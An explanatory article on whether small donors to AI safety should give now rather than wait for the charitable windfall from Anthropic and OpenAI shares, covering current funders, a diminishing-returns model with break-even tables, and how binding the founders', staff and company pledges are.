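# Giving to AI safety early, before money from Anthropic and OpenAI shares arrives

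## What money is expected, and who pays for AI safety work now?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical research on making these systems do what people intend, outside testing of new models, work on law and policy, and training people to do this work. Charitable donors pay for much of the work outside the AI companies, and a few very rich donors supply most of that money.

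The pool of donors may soon grow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth $232 billion at the listing (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and other employees have pledged part of their shares. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns a large stake in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The Windfall is the charitable money that people expect from shares in these two companies, whoever holds them.

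Some donors to AI safety think small gifts do more good now, while money is scarce, than they will once money from Anthropic and OpenAI shares arrives. They therefore favour front-loading, which means giving now what they would otherwise have given later.

### How shares become gifts

Young technology companies tend to be short of cash, so they pay their staff partly in shares, or in options to buy shares later at a preset price. While the company is private, that part of the pay is hard to spend, because no public exchange trades the shares and the company usually controls whether and when staff can sell. An employee can be worth $20 million on paper and still have only her salary to give from. She may not be able to borrow against the shares either. A commenter on the forum post *What do we know about AI company employee giving?* wrote that OpenAI does not let its employees do this.

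Before a company lists, its staff can usually sell some of their shares only through an arranged sale called a tender offer. Anthropic opened one in February 2026, less than two weeks after a funding round valued it at $380 billion. Current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares, the AI news site Transformer reported in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Buyers reportedly struggled to find employees willing to sell, and many staff seemed to think the company was worth more than the offer price. When Anthropic listed nine months later, it was valued at nearly four times as much.

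A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), opens a company's shares to the general public. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed a confidential draft of its registration papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and in November it sold shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. According to figures in Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, the company itself sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer. Existing shareholders sold the other 24 million, worth about $2 billion at the offer price. Little of the money raised can therefore ever reach a charity, and the Windfall lies in the shares that staff and founders still hold.

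Most of those shares cannot be sold yet. A lock-up is a period after a listing, often 180 days, in which insiders may not sell. It is meant to stop them from dumping stock straight after the listing, as Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Many of its employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, the Associated Press reported in a story on KSL.

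Employees who do give can use two tools that most donors lack or seldom use. One is the employer match, in which the company adds its own shares to an employee's charitable pledge. If the company adds three shares for each one pledged, a pledge of 100 shares puts 400 into charity. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of equity in this way, using a separate class of stock.

The other is the donor-advised fund (DAF), a charitable account with a sponsoring organisation. The donor puts in cash or shares, which she cannot take back, and claims the tax deduction immediately. She can then recommend grants from the account at any time, with no deadline under US law. She can therefore get the deduction years before any working charity receives the money.

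Money in a DAF is also limited to 501(c)(3) organisations, a US tax category that includes ordinary charities. Gifts to these organisations are deductible, but they may lobby only a little. Gifts to 501(c)(4) organisations, which include many advocacy groups, are not deductible, but the organisations may lobby freely. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, a 2025 post on the discussion site LessWrong, warned about the DAF restriction and rated some lobbying work well above anything a 501(c)(3) could do, though that rating is open to dispute. One commenter on the post had put a good part of his wealth into a DAF the year before and regretted it because of the restriction.

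### The present funders

The largest source of money for AI safety is the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2011 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up a foundation, Good Ventures, to give most of it away. Its partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient is a grantmaker, meaning its staff find and evaluate projects and direct other people's charitable money to them. Across all its causes, which also include global health and farm animal welfare, it directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which just over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

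Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has risen fast. It spent $168 million on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to spend over $1 billion in 2026, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Even its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in March that AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026.

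These figures are commitments, some of which cover several years. They include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The organisations will spend only part of the total in 2026 and will carry the rest into the years when the Windfall may arrive.

The most useful count for the whole field is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website where donors fund projects that anyone can propose, and it last updated its list of funders on 1 November 2026. The totals in the table are sums of its rows.

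| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A Swiss nonprofit that seeks no donations |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | More than a dozen donors |
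| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn; in 2026 also Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 | Several donors |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Various |
| **Total** | **about 566** | **about 1,850** | |

By this count, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million because Manifund adds up the public grant lists of two funds, one of which also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. Using Coefficient's figure, its share for 2025 is 69%.

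The estimate for 2026 is less reliable, and its least certain part is the $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a category that also covers biological and cyber threats and the effects of AI on young people. By 1 November it had not published a list of those grants. If the foundation's $250 million is left out, Coefficient's share for 2026 is 62%. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

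Some money also appears twice in the table. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and gave between $33 million and $41 million a year from 2023 to 2025. Its main 2026 round recommended $63 million, more than double the top of its estimate, largely because Moskovitz joined as a second funder and put in $29 million. He is also a backer of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that runs a similar process, so his and Tuna's money reaches the field through more than one row. Some of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's row goes to causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the AI share of its 2025 round at 86%.

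Small donors account for very little of the money in these numbers. These are individuals who give from hundreds of dollars to a few hundred thousand a year out of income or savings. Coefficient looks for partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview advises people who give at least $1 million a year. Most small donors either give directly to an organisation or use an open fund. One such fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, but its public database records only $1.2 million for 2025, and the fund closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and Manifund together expect to give about $12 million this year, well under 1% of the total. Manifund's list leaves out gifts that individuals make directly to organisations, so small donors' real share is larger, though nobody seems to have measured it.

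Little of the growth in 2026 comes from newly rich AI staff. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Manifund's July edition on LessWrong, observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. These established funders are moving faster for other reasons. Coefficient, the largest funder, is doing so because many experts now think transformative AI may arrive sooner, and because it wants the field to be ready for a possible wave of new money. It writes that "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years," which is a version of the front-loading argument. A small donor who gives this year joins a field whose income has roughly tripled since last year.

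The Windfall also overlaps with existing funding. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025, as a spokesperson told the *New York Times* and KSL repeated.

Even so, the Windfall is far larger. The whole field's expected giving for 2026 equals about 0.8% of the $232 billion that Anthropic's staff reportedly held at the listing. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. Paying out a tenth of that each year would come to about $37 billion, as TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* recounts. Her estimate predates the listing and covers all charitable causes, and the share that will go to AI safety is unknown. Berger, whose organisation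 expects to handle some of the money, would not predict even how large the organisation itself would become when Smith (2026) interviewed him for *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, published in September: "we have basically no idea what the future would bring."

### From a debate among shareholders to a question for ordinary donors

The case for giving early began as advice to insiders. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* urged people who held shares in leading AI companies, and who meant to give some of them to AI safety, to sell and donate most of that portion at once. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, published on 3 December 2025, Jeff Kaufman (2025) applied the idea to people without such shares. Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project and blogs as jefftk, normally gives away half of his income. He was considering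 drawing on his savings to give more that year, and used a short worked example to explain why. Others joined the discussion over the following weeks, including Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving, who published a post in early February 2026. By March, after Anthropic's tender offer, Transformer was reporting on the debate. The prediction market that Kaufman cited had put the median date for a listing at June 2027, about seven months after the listing took place.

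An employee with shares has to decide whether to sell them as well as when to give, and her answer depends partly on what she thinks the company will be worth. The small donor's problem is simpler to state. She has already decided to give a fixed sum to AI safety, and she has to judge whether it will do more good if she gives it this year, invests it and gives it later with any gains or losses, or splits it between years. Moving it into a donor-advised fund this year secures the tax deduction but counts as waiting, because no AI safety group receives anything until she recommends a grant.

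## Why would money coming later be a reason to give now?

Charities tend to pay for their best work first, so an extra dollar usually does less good at an organisation that already has plenty of money. The good an extra dollar does, given what an organisation or field already receives, is its marginal value. If the Windfall makes AI safety groups much richer, the marginal value of a gift to them should fall, which gives small donors a reason to give before then. But a donor who waits can invest the money and give more later, so she has to compare the fall in marginal value with the return she could earn.

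### Kaufman's example

Kaufman's post on jefftk gives an example in which other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and one more donor has $200,000 for it. If she gives everything now, the charity gets $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If she splits her money evenly between the two years, it gets $1.1 million and $10.1 million. The $100,000 she would hold back by splitting would add 9% to the charity's funding this year, compared with 1% next year. Kaufman expected giving everything now to do more good.

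He already regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, before Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began to fund it.

The example works only if each extra dollar does less good as the charity's funding grows. If the charity could use its ten-millionth dollar as well as its first, the $100,000 gift would do equal good in either year, despite the different percentages. A commenter asked how quickly the value of money falls at charities like these, and Kaufman replied that his point was more about smoother funding, which he thought was usually much more valuable to projects.

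The two ideas are closer than his reply suggests. Smoother funding helps a charity mainly because an extra dollar does more in a lean year than in a rich one, which is what it means for marginal value to fall as funding rises. Smoothing also spares the charity some of the strain of growing very fast, and Kaufman had learned from running his biosecurity project that programmes take time to scale. But a small gift does little to reduce that strain. In his example, the charity has to grow more than eightfold in a year if the donor gives everything now, and about ninefold if she splits her money. A charity can also do some smoothing itself by saving part of a rich year's income for later, but it can rarely spend next year's gifts this year.

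In the example, next year's $10 million is certain and the $100,000 that the donor holds back earns nothing. Kaufman wrote that Anthropic could fail, that a listing could take a long time, or that its employees could want to fund different things. Michael Dickens, a commenter on the post, guessed that there was a 30% chance of a listing by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance that it would never happen. Anthropic listed within a year. The missing investment return is harder to dismiss, because a donor who could earn enough in a year should wait even if the marginal value of donations is falling.

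### Weighing the gift against an investment return

Suppose the marginal value of a dollar is proportional to 1/F^h, where F is the funding an organisation receives in a year and h measures how fast the marginal value falls as funding grows. If h is 0, the marginal value does not fall. If h is 1, doubling the funding halves the marginal value, and the total good done grows with the logarithm of funding. If h is between 0 and 1, 10% more funding lowers the marginal value by a little under h times 10%.

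Call this year's funding F1 and next year's F2. A dollar given now does good in proportion to 1/F1^h. A dollar invested for a year at a return of r grows to 1 + r dollars, and these do good in proportion to (1 + r)/F2^h. Giving now is therefore better when

(F2/F1)^h > 1 + r

The left side is how much a dollar achieves this year divided by how much it would achieve next year. The right side is how many dollars the donor would have next year for each dollar she holds back this year. The formula assumes that her gift is small compared with the organisation's budget. It also assumes that next year's funding is known, which is never true.

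The table below uses Kaufman's tenfold growth and a return of 40%, which would be a very good year for most investors.

| h | Good done by $1 now, relative to $1 next year | Good done by $1 now, relative to $1.40 next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.90 |
| 0.146 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.375 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.1 |

The donor breaks even when h is about 0.15, which means that doubling an organisation's funding lowers the value of the next dollar by only about 10%. A donor who expects funding to grow tenfold in a year should therefore give now unless she thinks the value of the next dollar hardly falls as funding grows. Even if she could double her money in a year, the break-even h would be only 0.30.

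Kaufman's 9% and 1% correspond to an h of 1. The good done by a small gift is then proportional to the percentage it adds, so the second $100,000 does about nine times as much good this year as next. If h is 0.375, it does only a little over twice as much.

One way to choose a sensible value for h is to rank all the projects a field could fund by how much good each does per dollar. Usually a few are excellent and most are mediocre. The forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* connects this ranking to the formula. "Isoelastic" is economists' word for curves of the form 1/F^h, and a Pareto distribution is a heavy-tailed pattern that also describes large fortunes fairly well. Suppose that funders pay for the best projects first. If each doubling of the quality bar halves the amount of money that projects above the bar could use, then h is 1. If each doubling cuts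 that amount to about 16% of what it was, then h is 0.375. In that case good projects are closer together in quality, so funders can spend much more before they reach noticeably worse ones.

Both values come from Open Philanthropy. According to the same post, it used 0.375 in 2021 to model the returns to giving through GiveWell, and later wrote that it tends to treat returns to grantmaking as "logarithmic by default", which means an h of 1. Both are well above the 0.15 needed for Kaufman's case.

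GiveWell, however, mostly funds health programmes in poor countries, and its researchers can estimate how many deaths a programme prevents per dollar. Nobody has measured h for AI safety, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Much of the field's work aims to prevent catastrophes that have not happened, so there is no count of successes to compare with spending. Papers and laws can be counted, but one paper may be worth a hundred others. The field's better-funded years also differed in other ways, with more capable AI systems, more trained researchers looking for work, and more attention from politicians.

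Models of when to spend on AI safety rely on guesses. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls the whole budget for reducing risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Each year this funder decides how much to spend on research and how much on influencing AI developers. Cook and Corlouer concluded that the field should spend at least 5% of its capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, when it was spending at most 3%. They stressed that inputs such as diminishing returns were their own guesses. With those inputs, starting with ten times as much money only about doubled the model's measure of success, from 0.32 to 0.67.

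In their model, milder diminishing returns favour spending faster, whereas in the formula above, steeper diminishing returns favour giving now. The results differ because of who controls the money. When returns diminish steeply, a funder who controls all of it spreads it out to avoid spending too much in any one year. A small donor cannot change what the others give, so she does best to give in the year when they give least.

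The value of h also depends on whether F is one charity's budget or the whole field's. It should be higher for a single charity, because a charity can run out of good uses for money while the field still has others. A donor who switches between these two meanings of F partway through the argument will get the wrong answer.

### When many donors hold the same shares

The LessWrong post *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* makes a similar case to people who own shares in AI companies. It estimated in 2025 that the AI safety community was worth tens of billions of dollars but spent hundreds of millions a year, or a few percent of its wealth. Much of the rest was in shares that the owners could not easily sell, and the post predicted that spending would jump once they could. It suggested that several Anthropic employees might set up something like Open Philanthropy if the company's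 value rose fivefold and they could sell their shares. Anthropic's offer price valued it at five times the $300 billion that Kaufman cited in December 2025, although most staff cannot sell yet.

They also expected money from other sources, because rich people outside the field, including the investor Paul Tudor Jones, were starting to worry about AI, and governments might spend more. Since returns diminish within each year, they argued, donors as a group should spread their giving over time. They said explicitly that this was no reason to neglect later years. For a small donor, the advice favors giving early more strongly, because she can expect the large shareholders to concentrate their giving after the lock-up ends, and her own gifts are too small to even out the total over time.

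Their most distinctive argument is about investment returns. A shareholder who waits hopes her shares will rise so that she can give more. But many other safety donors hold the same shares, or shares that move with them. If hers rise, so do theirs, and each dollar buys less because everyone has more to give at the same time.

The formula can show how much this matters. Suppose that others' giving would grow by a factor of m anyway, and that it also rises in proportion to the return on the shares. Next year's funding is then m × (1 + r) times this year's, and giving now is better when

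m^h > (1 + r)^(1 − h)

The donor's return still counts, but for less when other donors hold the same shares. If h is 0.375, a 40% gain is worth about as much to her as a 23% gain would be if nobody else held the shares. If h is 0.5, it is worth about as much as an 18% gain, and if h is 1 it is worth nothing, because the fall in marginal value cancels it. Shared holdings also soften losses, because if the shares halve in value, other donors give less and each dollar she has left does more good. This weakens the case for waiting to profit from a boom, but it does not show that waiting loses money.

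It also assumes that donors give more as soon as their shares rise. Some will not. Those who have promised a percentage of their wealth rather than a fixed sum are the most likely to give more right away.

The LessWrong post adds that AI shares probably do best if the technology advances quickly, and in that case later gifts may have little time to work. The formula leaves this out. Including it would further discount money given later, and this extra discount would be largest when the shares had done best.

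Policy work has a version of this problem that doesn't depend on safety donors. The same writers estimate that AI safety spending on influencing US policy was about $10 million a year in 2025, while figures in the AI industry had announced plans to spend over $100 million opposing regulation. These opponents also own AI shares, so a boom would increase both sides' budgets and raise the price of political influence. If AI became a major issue for voters, politicians would also pay more attention to public opinion. Money might then sway them less, but that is speculative because issues voters care about also attract a lot of money.

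How much of this applies to a small donor depends on what she does with the money while she waits. If she buys AI shares, she is in the same position as the insiders, and her returns are very hard to predict. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (The National, 2026) reports that Anthropic closed at $97.17 on its first day. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German stock-news article, reports that the shares had touched $73.85 by 25 November and closed at $106.45 on 30 November. If she keeps the money in a savings account, it isn't tied to other donors' wealth, but it has no prospect of a 40% return. A global index fund is somewhere in between, because MSCI added Anthropic to its global indices on 30 November and funds that follow them now own some of it.

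### How likely is a tenfold increase?

The break-even h of 0.15 depends on funding growing tenfold in a year. Kaufman chose tenfold growth to illustrate a point about one charity, not as a forecast for the field. In a comment on the post a week later, Vasco Grilo tested the figure against giving related to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible with its money and time. He put this giving at around $900 million a year, with AI safety only one of the causes it funds. If all of it grew tenfold in 2026, it would reach $9 billion, or 3% of the $300 billion valuation Kaufman had used. Grilo thought the largest funders would already have moved money between years to even out its marginal value, and doubted they could have misjudged the coming funding so badly.

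The valuation has changed a lot since then. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reported that the $1.5 trillion at the listing was a "fully diluted" figure, so it includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive but do not yet own. Grilo's $9 billion is 0.6% of that. The National put the company's value at about $1.27 trillion after the first day's trading, counting only existing shares, which makes the $9 billion 0.7%.

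On either count, his objection looks much weaker than it did in 2025. But the company's total value is a poor guide to what donors can give, because outside investors own much of it and most have promised nothing to charity. The staff's $232 billion of shares is a better base. $9 billion is 3.9% of that, which would be a lot for staff to give in a single year, particularly one that begins during the lock-up.

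The starting point has also risen. Coefficient Giving expects to spend over $1 billion on AI this year and has given GiveWell another $1 billion, according to the forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*. Those two sums alone are more than double Grilo's $900 million. Ten times their total would be $20 billion, or nearly 9% of what the staff held.

For AI safety alone, Manifund's list of funders gives a base of about $1.85 billion in 2026. The next table shows what different growth rates would require in 2027, and the value of h above which a donor should give now if the money would otherwise earn 10% or 40% over the year.

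| Growth in one year | Total in 2027 ($ billion) | Extra money needed ($ billion) | Extra as a share of staff's $232 billion | Break-even h at a 10% return | Break-even h at a 40% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| 2 times | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.8% | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 3 times | 5.6 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 10 times | 18.5 | 16.7 | 7.2% | 0.04 | 0.15 |

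Giving to AI safety could grow one and a half times without the Windfall, since Coefficient Giving increased its giving across all causes by more than that in 2025. Doubling or tripling it would take between 1% and 2% of the staff's shares in a year, or less if Anthropic's founders or the OpenAI Foundation supplied part of the money. A tenfold rise would take over 7%, all of it given to AI safety. The staff could afford that, but it would be a very fast start.

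If funding doubles or triples, the case for giving now depends much more on the return on the donor's savings. With a doubling, a donor whose savings earn 10% should still give now if h is above about 0.14, and both of Open Philanthropy's values are. A donor who expects to earn 40% needs an h of 0.49. Waiting would then be better at GiveWell's value of 0.375, but giving now would still be better at the logarithmic default.

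Only one real year is available as a check. By Manifund's count, AI safety funding in 2026 will be 3.3 times what it was in 2025, when Kaufman was deciding, even without much money from newly rich AI staff. With a 40% return, the break-even h would have been about 0.28, so a donor who gave in 2025 probably did better than one who waited. Multi-year grants and double counting inflate the 2026 total, so actual spending is growing by less than that.

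Tenfold growth is easier to imagine at a single charity. Coefficient Giving recently approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It had first spoken with him 12 days earlier. When a large funder backs a small group in this way, the group can go from having too little money to having more than it can quickly use, and a donor who liked the group should have given before then.

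Kaufman's example ignores that she could give to a different group next year. Suppose her favourite charity gets $10 million next year, while another charity, which does 80% as much good per dollar as the favourite does now, is still short of money. If she waits and earns 10%, each dollar she has now will do 88% as much good as it would have done this year. If she earns 40%, it will do 112% as much, so she should have waited. Funding growth at one charity can therefore reduce the good her donation does by at most the gap between that charity and the best alternative that is still underfunded. Funding growth across the whole field can reduce it more, because the alternatives get funded too.

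The same point applies to groups that the new donors do not fund. Another commenter on Kaufman's post, Davidmanheim, thought that Anthropic's listing probably would not help Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, but told donors who value research into the inner workings of AI models to expect an influx of funding. If a group will receive about as much next year as it does this year, the left side of the formula is 1, and any positive return is a reason to wait.

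## How much has been pledged, and how binding are the pledges?

Anthropic, its staff and its seven founders have together set aside or promised about 3 billion of the company's shares, nearly 18% of the company, for charity and other public purposes. The shares were worth about $248 billion at the listing price of $83, and about $318 billion at the 30 November closing price of $106.45.

Much of the pledged money may never reach a charity. The founders can withdraw their promise, which makes up almost half of the total. Staff seem to have handed over only a small part of what they pledged, and Anthropic owns the fund that holds about half of the rest.

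| | Shares (million) | Value at $83 ($ billion) | Value at $106.45 ($ billion) | Can the donor back out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 70 | 90 | Anthropic owns the fund |
| Staff pledges (estimate) | about 242 | 20 | 26 | Probably, until staff donate the shares |
| Employer match | over 550 | 46 | 59 | Anthropic owes it only when staff donate |
| Founders' promise | about 1,352 | 112 | 144 | Yes |
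| **Total** | **about 2,990** | **248** | **318** | |

The last column does not add up exactly because of rounding. These figures exclude the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved into a nonprofit. Moskovitz and Tuna have not made the size of that Anthropic stake public.

### Anthropic's own fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The plan needed stockholders' approval, and the fund was to be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic (Sultan and Shah, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*). After the listing, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put 846.8 million shares into the fund.

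Anthropic owns the fund, so these shares have not left the company as a donation would. Anthropic has said it might use the fund for large gifts to nonprofits or for direct payments to particular groups of people. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reported that the company gave the effects of AI on workers as an example of a problem that might need "bolder approaches". Payments to workers could do a lot of good, but they would not add to any charity's budget. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political contributions.

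When Anthropic announced the fund, it did not explain who would choose the recipients or how the fund would turn shares into money. Jay Ritter, who directs a research programme on IPOs at the University of Florida, told the Associated Press that donations might come from selling shares or from future dividends, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The choice affects timing, because a fund that relied on dividends would have nothing to give until Anthropic began paying them.

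The only commitment linked to the fund so far is $200 million to study the effects of AI on workers. *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report, counts this as the fund's first commitment, although Anthropic promised the money before it announced the fund. The $200 million is less than 0.3% of the fund's value at the listing.

The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50%. UA.News puts the first threshold at $124.50 a share, 17% above the closing price on 30 November. Two per cent of the company is about 340 million shares, which would be worth about $42 billion at that price. A boom would therefore raise the price of the fund's shares and could also increase their number. This strengthens the argument that later money will be most plentiful when AI shares have done well.

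### What staff have pledged

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its matching programme, Hürriyet Daily News reported. The company adds three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff, and one for each share donated by newer staff. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* quotes the plan's terms, which set a one-to-one match for anyone whose offer letter came on or after 17 May 2024.

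Anthropic's matching commitment is easier to measure than its staff's pledges. In its prospectus, the document a company must file before it lists, Anthropic said it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September, according to UA.News. Staff would have pledged about 183 million shares if Anthropic matched every pledged share with three of its own, or about 550 million if it matched every pledge one for one.

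TechCrunch put the staff's pledges at about $23 billion. At $95 a share, roughly the price it used, that is 242 million shares. The number is consistent with the reserve if about 84% of the reserved shares are there to match pledges at three to one:

- 462 million reserved shares match 154 million shares from longer-serving staff.
- The other 88 million reserved shares match 88 million shares from newer staff.

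The 84% is the weak point in this calculation, but the result does not depend strongly on it. If the figure were 70%, staff would have pledged about 293 million shares, or $28 billion at $95 a share. If it were 95%, they would have pledged about 202 million, or $19 billion. Whatever the split, the company's match is the larger part of the money, because it can never be smaller than what staff give.

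If the figure of 242 million shares is right and half of the 5,300 employees take part, the average participant has pledged about 91,000 shares, worth $7.6 million at the listing price. Former employees may have pledged some of the shares, and a few hundred early staff probably pledged most of them.

Anthropic and its staff have already given away some shares that they can't take back. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense in the third quarter of 2026 to match shares that employees donated in August, and in October it covered the expense with about 28 million shares, Protos reported. Anthropic matches each donated share with one to three of its own, so employees must have donated between 9 million and 28 million shares. Including the match, the donations total 37 million to 56 million shares, worth $3.1 billion to $4.6 billion at the listing price.

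Some of these shares are probably in donor-advised funds, because Anthropic works with companies that run them. Daffy is one, according to KSL. So even the most secure part of the staff's pledges may not reach working charities soon.

The August match was only about 5% as large as the reserve, so most of the staff's pledged shares have yet to be transferred. As UA.News noted, those transfers depend on the staff keeping their word. An employee who backs out also cancels the match, so on the older terms charities lose four times what she keeps. This gives anyone who cares at all about the charities she chose a strong reason to follow through, which makes the staff's pledges more dependable than ordinary promises of the same size.

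Anthropic also gives employees votes on certain matters through Class E shares, which have no economic value. Employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Anthropic's other shareholders bear the cost of the match, as Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* pointed out before the listing. The company issues extra shares, known as Class N, instead of paying cash, which leaves everyone else owning a slightly smaller part of the company. Class N shares carry no vote but turn into ordinary shares when the holder sells them, so it is reasonable to value them at the market price.

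### The founders' promise

Anthropic's seven founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, a Chinese-language report that draws on Fortune. They have promised 80% of those shares, about 1.35 billion, to charity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, first made the promise in a January 2026 essay arguing that people who get rich from AI have a duty to deal with its economic consequences.

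Reports put very different values on this promise, mostly because the share price has moved so much. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the last private price, $58.90. The Associated Press used the listing price and got $112 billion. At the price investors paid in March 2025, the same shares would have been worth about $7.6 billion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, also ties the size of Anthropic's giving to its share price.

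The pledges by Anthropic's founders have no legal force. The company's prospectus describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, Faisal reported, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They may use private foundations or donor-advised funds as well as ordinary charities. No charity could sue if a founder changed their mind, and the prospectus wording also makes it hard for an investor to complain.

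The founders have turned a small part of their holdings into cash. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sold shares at $25.91 each in a tender offer that Protos dates to April. According to KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), nearly all the existing shares sold in the listing were also theirs, and came to a little over 1% of their holdings. It is not clear how much of this money they plan to give away. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

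The founders' promise may also overlap with the staff's pledges, because the founders are employees too and some of the shares they have promised could be among those the company has agreed to match. If so, adding the two together counts those shares twice. The overlap cannot exceed the staff's pledges, which are worth about $20 billion at the listing price. The match is not a double count, because the company is giving new shares.

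Anthropic says that the fund, the founders' promise and the matching programme together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, compared with nearly 18% in the table. Shares that staff and the company had already donated might explain part of the difference.

### OpenAI's foundation and staff

The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2025, when OpenAI was valued at $500 billion. Each further $100 billion of valuation adds about $26 billion. The stake is legally much more secure than the Anthropic founders' promise, because a nonprofit already owns the shares and nobody has to donate them.

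The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience but has set no period for spending it. It could keep this promise by spending $2.5 billion a year over ten years, which is more than Manifund expects all AI safety funders to give in 2026, or $500 million a year over fifty years. Either amount would be shared with medical research. The commitment is less than a fifth of what the foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth in 2025, and the foundation has announced no plan to spend the rest.

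OpenAI's staff could not donate their shares for about 18 months, until the company allowed it again in late 2025. Nobody seems to have published a total for what they have given or pledged since. They are probably a smaller source of money than Anthropic's staff, if only because OpenAI does not appear to have offered a donation match on the scale of Anthropic's.

### What the $156 billion and $37 billion figures measure

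One figure often cited in discussions of the Windfall is TechCrunch's total of about $156 billion. It adds the Public Benefit Fund ($80 billion), the company's match ($53 billion) and the staff's pledges ($23 billion), all valued at about $95 a share. It leaves out the founders and OpenAI.

The $156 billion is the market value of a block of shares on one day. At the 23 November closing price of $87.64, the same block was worth about $12 billion less. Just over half of the $156 billion is in a fund that Anthropic owns, and Anthropic might use some of it to pay individuals. Most of the rest depends on staff donating shares that they could not yet donate when TechCrunch made its estimate.

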